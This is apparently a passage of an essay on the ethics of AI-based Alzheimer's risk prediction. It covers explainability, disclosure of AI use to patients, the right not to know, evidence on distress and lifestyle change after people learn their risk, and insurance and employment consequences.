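| Disclosure | Did the doctor use AI? | A program estimated the risk |
| Intelligibility | How do AI systems work in general? | Such programs learn from past patients whose later diagnosis is known |
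| Interpretability | How does this system work? | Whose data the developers used, how often the system was right, and which results it can give |
| Explainability | Why did it give this result? | What in this person's scan led to this score |

Ursin and colleagues hold that doctors always owe patients disclosure, which is one of four levels of explanation. Doctors should be able to offer the other three too, but how much they explain should depend on the patient's wishes and the stakes. The stakes are higher when a decision leads to invasive treatment, is hard to reverse or could reduce quality of life. A lung cancer diagnosis that points to surgery, for example, calls for all four levels. Disclosure is enough when estimating someone's age from an X-ray.

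It is harder to decide how many of the four levels to offer with an Alzheimer's forecast. The forecast does not lead to invasive treatment in a person without symptoms, but the person cannot unlearn it and may live with it for decades. That probably justifies offering all four.

The 2023 position is more practical and requires less of doctors than the 2021 paper, which held that "respect for autonomy demands explicability". Interpretability is the most useful level for someone deciding whether to take a test. A person considering Ding and colleagues' model would have needed to know that 6 of the 13 positive results were wrong in its outside test of 40 people with memory loss. Knowing which brain regions influenced the score would have added little.

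Such facts can also go out of date, because a model that keeps learning from new patients may stop performing as it did in its tests. According to Ursin and his co-authors, US regulators had so far approved only systems that stay fixed.

### Accuracy or explanation

According to Ursin and colleagues, the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accurate results matter more in medicine than the ability to explain them. This view has good precedent, since doctors have long prescribed some drugs because trials showed they worked, without knowing exactly how.

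Requiring explanations may also mean accepting worse predictions. Ursin and colleagues give the example of a "nearest neighbour" model, which compares a new image with the most similar ones on file. A doctor can explain its result by showing the patient those images. For an Alzheimer's forecast, the doctor could even say how many of the most similar people developed the disease, such as 9 out of 20. But these models are less accurate than deep-learning models.

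The best reply to London is that his argument requires proof of accuracy, and there is no published proof that either Ding and colleagues' model or ARC is accurate for individual asymptomatic people. Such proof takes years to get because researchers have to wait to see who develops the disease. Until then, an explanation might at least expose a faulty model, such as one that had learned to recognise a hospital's scanner instead of the disease.

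Ursin and colleagues also cite E. A. Holm, who defends using black boxes when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one. Alzheimer's prediction does not clearly meet that condition, because a correct prediction does not yet lead to treatment for an asymptomatic person and a wrong one may cause years of needless worry.

This reply supports keeping prediction within research for now, but it does not show that a model must always be explainable. If researchers followed several thousand symptom-free people for ten years and found that a model's risk estimates were accurate, not knowing which features of the scan mattered would be a weak reason to refuse the test to someone who asked for it. The 2021 claim that explainable AI is ethically necessary for clinical use is therefore too strong. Patients are more entitled to proper testing and an honest account of the results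 than to an explainable model.

### Telling patients about the AI

The 2021 paper left open whether doctors must tell patients that AI contributed to a result, and Ursin and colleagues answered this question in 2023. They argue that doctors should not lie when a patient asks, that presenting a result as purely human judgement is deceptive, and that doctors should not withhold information patients are likely to want. This is convincing, especially since disclosure takes only a sentence.

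The law that Ursin and colleagues cite to support disclosure is less clear. The German Civil Code requires doctors to explain the nature, risks and prospects of a procedure, unless the patient declines the explanation. This is a general duty, and one could dispute whether the "nature" of a scan includes the software that analyses it.

The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing and a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but no binding right to an explanation. A doctor who reviews the model's output before reaching a judgement could argue that the decision is not solely automated. German and EU law, as Ursin, Timmermann and Steger describe it, therefore favoured disclosure in 2023 without clearly requiring it in every case. The EU adopted its AI Act the following year, so their analysis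 cannot establish what the law requires now.

The data protection rule may matter more for the first step of the two-step screening plan, which involves no doctor. A duty to disclose would protect people's choice at that step only if someone told them before the program ran.

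## Choosing not to know, and the effects of learning one's risk

Some people who understand what a prediction can tell them would still rather not have it. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger defend their right to refuse, and urge caution partly because bad news can cause harm. Researchers have since given real results to several thousand people without cognitive impairment, who coped well on average. In one study, a large share of those offered results declined them.

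### The right not to know

Doctors normally have a duty to tell patients what they find, and Ursin and colleagues treat the right not to know as an exception. Ethicists first used this right to defend small interests, such as a parent's wish to be surprised by a baby's sex. It became more important when tests began to predict serious, untreatable diseases. A patient may also ask for a test and then not want the result, for instance because relatives are in the room when the doctor is about to give it. Ursin and colleagues hold that the doctor should then follow the patient's wishes, even if a caregiver disagrees.

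Ursin and colleagues allow a doctor to mention that a test exists, but the doctor may then seem to be recommending it, and the mention alone could cause worry. Goswami, Hartz and colleagues (2025), in *Research Participant Interest in Learning Results of Biomarker Tests for Alzheimer Disease*, interviewed 26 people who had turned down their own results. Nine said the offer had caused mild worry or thoughts about the disease, and none reported serious distress. Mentioning a test therefore seems fairly safe, at least for people already taking part in Alzheimer's research.

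Some ethicists doubt that refusing information is a good use of autonomy. According to DRZE's *The Right 'not' to know*, a German bioethics reference page, Ost accepts that refusing incidental findings can spare people distress but argues that it always reduces their autonomy. Ost is partly right, because people cannot plan for a risk they don't know about. But they lose much less autonomy if they can still ask later, and 20 of the 26 people in the interviews said they might change their minds.

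The rule about postponing disclosure is harder to defend. Ursin and colleagues allow doctors to use "reasonable discretion" to delay disclosure when a patient is in a bad psychological state. But they also warn that withholding a dementia diagnosis out of kindness may be paternalistic, and the same objection applies here. Delaying a test is easier to justify than delaying a result, because before the test the doctor has nothing to conceal.

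Patients seem to want a say in what they are told. In *A look into the future?*, Lenk, Duttge and colleagues (2019) surveyed 523 people in Germany, mostly patients and relatives of people with hereditary diseases. Only 1% wanted the doctor alone to decide what to tell them about incidental findings, while 80% wanted to discuss it in detail beforehand. A doctor could use that conversation to ask what the patient would want if they were in distress when the result arrived, so that any postponement would follow the patient's own instructions.

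### What people want and what they choose

Ursin and colleagues cite the same survey for their claim that most people want to know whether they will develop Alzheimer's and only 9.8% want no information. The survey dealt mainly with genetic findings, but this question did concern Alzheimer's. Lenk and colleagues asked people to imagine that a study had discovered by chance that they had a 50% chance of developing Alzheimer's dementia in about ten years. They could choose more than one answer:

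| Preferred response | Share |
|---|---|
| Brief information and immediate referral to a doctor | 56.1% |
| Brief information and a copy for the family doctor | 12.3% |
| Word of an "abnormality", then time to consider | 24.1% |
| No information | 9.8% |
| Don't know | 4.6% |

Ursin and colleagues leave out the 24.1% who wanted time to consider. These people did not refuse the information, but did not want it all at once. Their preferred solution may not work well in practice, because someone told of an "abnormality" after a dementia study can guess much of the rest.

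The scenario also assumed that the result already existed. Fewer people were interested in seeking one. When Lenk and colleagues described a cheap test for the risk of more than 250 genetic disorders, 48% said they would take it or were inclined to. Deciding whether to take such a test is closer to deciding whether to request an Alzheimer's forecast.

The paper's figures on German doctors come from a survey by Schweda, Kögel and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction and Early Detection of Alzheimer's Dementia*. The survey appears to have had answers from 108 medical professionals, though Ursin and colleagues say it covered 108 hospitals. Of the respondents, 81% accepted a right not to know and 75% said that results were always communicated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 56% must have said both.

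The two answers are compatible if doctors treat consent to a test as consent to hear the result. But a patient who changes their mind after the test would then have no protection. Only 10% said they communicated results solely on request, the practice closest to what Ursin and colleagues recommend. The survey may also apply more to patients with symptoms than to people without them, since it covered early detection in memory clinics as well as prediction.

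More recent surveys also find strong interest. In *Public attitudes toward dementia risk prediction*, Claus, Rosbergen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 687 people reached through a Dutch Alzheimer's charity's social media. About 66% wanted to know their ten-year risk of dementia, and 82% would want to know if a preventive drug existed. The researchers also held a discussion with nine older people, who were more hesitant. One was inclined to say yes but did not know how they would react to the news.

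Goswami and colleagues show that far more people can say they want their results than accept them when offered. In an earlier survey, 81% of participants in a long-running study of ageing at Washington University in St. Louis had wanted their results. The researchers then offered real results to 274 participants aged 65 or over with no cognitive impairment, and 110 (40%) declined. The offer included biomarker results, APOE genotype and an estimated five-year risk of the first signs of Alzheimer's dementia.

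The two percentages come from different sets of people, so we can't use them to work out how many people changed their minds. Fewer than 40% probably refused firmly, because Goswami and colleagues counted people who did not respond to a letter and two telephone messages as having declined. Accepting also meant joining a randomised trial and possibly waiting a year for the results. Even so, the gap is consistent with that for Huntington's disease, where about 70% of eligible people said they were interested in a test but only 17% took one over 22 years.

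Black participants declined more often than White participants (24 of 35 against 86 of 239), as did people with a parent who had Alzheimer's dementia (47% against 33%). Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and type of test. The second difference is surprising because a family history is often a reason for wanting to know, and more than half of the Dutch respondents gave it as one. A possible explanation from the interviews is that many people had watched a relative or friend deteriorate, and expected that knowing their own risk would make them see every forgotten name as the start of the disease.

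Of the 26 people interviewed, 21 said that knowing would be a burden. Sixteen mentioned the lack of treatment or the limited use of the result, nine did not want to worry their families, and eight had already made plans. The last group counts against the argument that people need a forecast to plan. The interviews cannot be used to explain why Black participants declined more often, since only three interviewees were Black.

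Many more people can accept their results when they choose earlier in the process. Golan Shekhtman, Schnaider Beeri and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional response to amyloid beta status disclosure among research participants*, offered results to people in Israel who had agreed to an amyloid scan, and only three refused. The participants in Israel knew before the scan that they could have the result, whereas those in St. Louis had joined a study whose researchers told them they would not receive theirs.

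### Distress after a result

Ursin and colleagues list depression, psychiatric hospitalisation, stigma and suicide among the possible harms of disclosure. Their suicide figures come from Denmark, where people diagnosed with dementia were three times as likely as others to die by suicide in the first month after diagnosis, although their rate was lower in the long run. But these people already had dementia, so the figures don't measure how dangerous a forecast is for someone without symptoms.

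Studies of disclosure also cannot show whether learning one's risk affects the suicide rate. Suicide is too rare for a study of a few hundred people to detect a change, and researchers have mostly measured mood and distress instead.

Hartz, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *No cognitive or psychological impact from returning research Alzheimer disease biomarkers*, report the trial that the St. Louis participants were invited to join. The researchers recruited 341 people and randomly assigned those who agreed to learn their results to get them either within weeks or a year later. Because both groups had chosen to learn their results, a difference between them should reflect the effect of knowing. Results went to 147 people, although the group sizes given in the abstract (70 early and 66 delayed) add up to only 136.

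Among people with elevated amyloid, the two groups' changes in depression scores differed by 0.7 points, with a margin of error from 0.0 to 1.3. The researchers had set the threshold for a clinically significant decline at more than 4 points. The difference in thinking ability came closer to its threshold. It was 0.10, with a margin of error extending to 0.25, just below the 0.26 that would have counted as significant.

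This is good evidence against a large average effect on people who choose to know. It doesn't support giving results to everyone, because fewer than half of the 341 people received them, and those who expected to suffer most may well have stayed out. An average can also hide a few people who react badly, and yearly assessments can miss distress that passes within weeks.

Grill, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Amyloid Imaging and APOE Genotype Disclosure and Short-Term Psychological Distress*, looked for such early distress. They studied 3,414 people aged 55 to 80 without cognitive impairment, who were being screened for trials of lecanemab. Each person learned their amyloid level and their APOE genotype at the same visit. One to three days later, staff telephoned and asked how often they had intrusive thoughts about the result or tried to avoid thinking about it. Scores could range from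 0 to 75, and the averages were:

| Amyloid on the scan | No copy of APOE ε4 | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detected | 5.5 | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| Intermediate | 4.9 | 9.3 | 13.9 |
| Elevated | 8.7 | 10.4 | 14.1 |

People with elevated amyloid and two copies of ε4 had the highest average distress score, but no group's average reached the threshold for clinical significance. Individual scores in this highest-scoring group varied widely, so some people were probably much more distressed than the group's average. Scores also tended to be higher among women, younger participants, people with a family history and people already worried about their memory. Family history and worry are also likely reasons for requesting a test, so people who ask their doctors for one may be more distressed than the average participant.

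The setting may have made the news easier to bear, because people with intermediate or elevated amyloid became eligible for a drug trial. Someone who gets the same result from a memory clinic does not have that prospect. The study also had no comparison group or long follow-up. *Long-Term Recall of Amyloid PET Results* (2025) notes that little research exists on what happens to people years after they learn their amyloid status.

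Still, the findings suggest that volunteers who want their results and receive counselling suffer less stress than doctors expected. In the German survey, 82% of the professionals thought that people who took a test would suffer high psychological stress.

### Changes in lifestyle

Ursin and colleagues count the chance to change an unhealthy lifestyle as a benefit of prediction. In a related study, Golan Shekhtman and colleagues asked 199 adults with normal cognition how motivated they were to change their lifestyle, before an amyloid scan and about six months after the result. On a five-point scale, motivation fell by 1.56 points among the 178 people without elevated amyloid and by 0.81 among the 21 with it.

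The fall in the first group makes sense, since the researchers asked how motivated people were "based on the scan result", and a good result gives little reason to change. But it could do harm if people conclude they no longer need to exercise. The fall in the second group is harder to explain. Their median age was about 81, and the researchers had told them that elevated amyloid predicts less at that age.

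The evidence is too weak to show that a bad result discourages people. The study had no control group, and four in five participants began with high or very high motivation, so it had more room to fall than to rise. The researchers also excluded people with significant depression or anxiety, and they measured motivation instead of behaviour. They cite an American study of 80 people in which those with elevated amyloid reported making more changes to their health habits.

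Pozzi, Solivani and colleagues (2026) also report a better outcome in *Dementia risk factors and biomarkers in subjective cognitive decline*. At an Italian prevention clinic, they gave 42 people a blood biomarker result, their APOE genotype and an estimate of their dementia risk. Afterwards, 25 said they were more motivated to change their lifestyle. However, they answered about a week later, and the clinic had also given them personal advice on reducing their risk, so the advice may have helped more than the forecast.

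A forecast may also be too low to prompt action. The median Dutch respondent said they would take preventive measures at a ten-year risk of 50%. Someone who held to that answer would do nothing about a risk of 20%, even though exercise might still help. The hope that people will adopt better habits is therefore a weak reason to offer a test.

### Results from an app or a commercial laboratory

Like paying customers, the volunteers in these studies chose to learn their results, but they are otherwise poor substitutes for customers. The volunteers in St. Louis were better educated and better off than the general population, and 87% of those in the lecanemab trials were White. Trained investigators taught the trial volunteers what their results could mean before giving them the results in person, and encouraged them to bring someone along, whereas a customer may read the results alone in an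 email.

Counselling can also prevent mistakes about which test to take. *Now is the time* (2026) warns that a person from an affected family may ask for an APOE test when they need a test for the early-onset genes. A counsellor who takes a family history can notice this, but the mistake may go unnoticed when someone orders a test online. The Italian clinic comes closest to ordinary care because people could refer themselves. Only one of the 42 said they needed psychological support, but the clinic's patients had noticed problems with their memory, and they too received a structured explanation.

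This gap in the evidence matters more as tests spread. According to *Worry and Anxiety in the Era of Early Diagnosis* (2026), Alzheimer's blood tests have moved from specialists into American primary care. Worried people without impairment may want them even though guidelines advise against testing them. Roughly 30% to 50% of unimpaired people with elevated amyloid had no dementia symptoms after ten years. A worried person could easily miss this unless someone explains it.

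None of these disclosure studies gave people a prediction from a black-box model. Hartz and colleagues returned a five-year risk calculated from known biomarkers, genes and demographic details, and Pozzi and colleagues multiplied a baseline risk by a figure for each risk factor, so a doctor can say what went into either estimate. People may also react differently to different kinds of forecast. In the study by Grill and colleagues, concern about developing dementia changed with the amyloid result but not clearly with the APOE result. An unexplained score might worry people less than a scan showing amyloid, or it might worry them more because nobody could tell them what was wrong.

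### Insurance, work and driving

Learning one's risk can have practical consequences even for someone who takes the news calmly. According to Wittrock and Schmitz‐Luhn (2025), in *Alzheimer’s Disease Prediction and Implications for Insurance*, people may have to tell an insurer about a predictive result, which can make life or health insurance harder to get or more expensive. This gives people a financial reason not to know, because someone who has never taken a test has no result to report.

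Germany and the United States both protect genetic results better than other biomarker results. Germany's Genetic Diagnostics Act stops insurers from demanding genetic test results, with an exception for large life, disability and long-term care policies. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act covers health insurance but not life, disability or long-term care insurance. Both laws also restrict employers. It is unclear how either law would treat an AI forecast that combined a genetic test, such as APOE, with a non-genetic one, such as an amyloid scan.

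A predicted risk of Alzheimer's is less likely to affect health insurance in Germany, where most people belong to statutory insurers that set contributions by income. American law also stops most health insurers from charging more for an existing illness. The greater risk in both countries is therefore to private insurance for life, disability and long-term care. Long-term care insurance is a particular problem because a high risk of dementia gives people the most reason to buy it and insurers the most reason to ask about that risk.

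It is unclear how often such discrimination happens. Rahman‐Filipiak (2025), in *Developing an Approach to Legal and Ethical Risks of Clinical Use*, describes an expert meeting that the Alzheimer's Association held in December 2024 on discrimination in insurance, employment, housing and healthcare. The experts concluded that they first needed to establish what evidence existed. Only two of the 26 people interviewed in St. Louis gave insurance as a reason for declining, but Goswami and colleagues suggest that their participants' relative wealth may explain this.

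The disagreement over whether abnormal biomarkers amount to disease could matter here too. Applicants may have to state on a form whether they have Alzheimer's disease, and someone with elevated amyloid but no symptoms would have to answer yes under one definition and no under the other. *Biomarkers, diagnosis, and the meaning of disease* (2026) warns that a diagnosis without symptoms may affect employment and finances as well as insurance.

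Ursin and colleagues also report fears that people will lose their jobs or driving licences, but give no figures for either. A forecast would be a poor reason to dismiss someone or withdraw a licence, since a person without symptoms may work and drive as well as anyone else. An employer or licensing authority that doubts someone's present abilities could assess those abilities directly.
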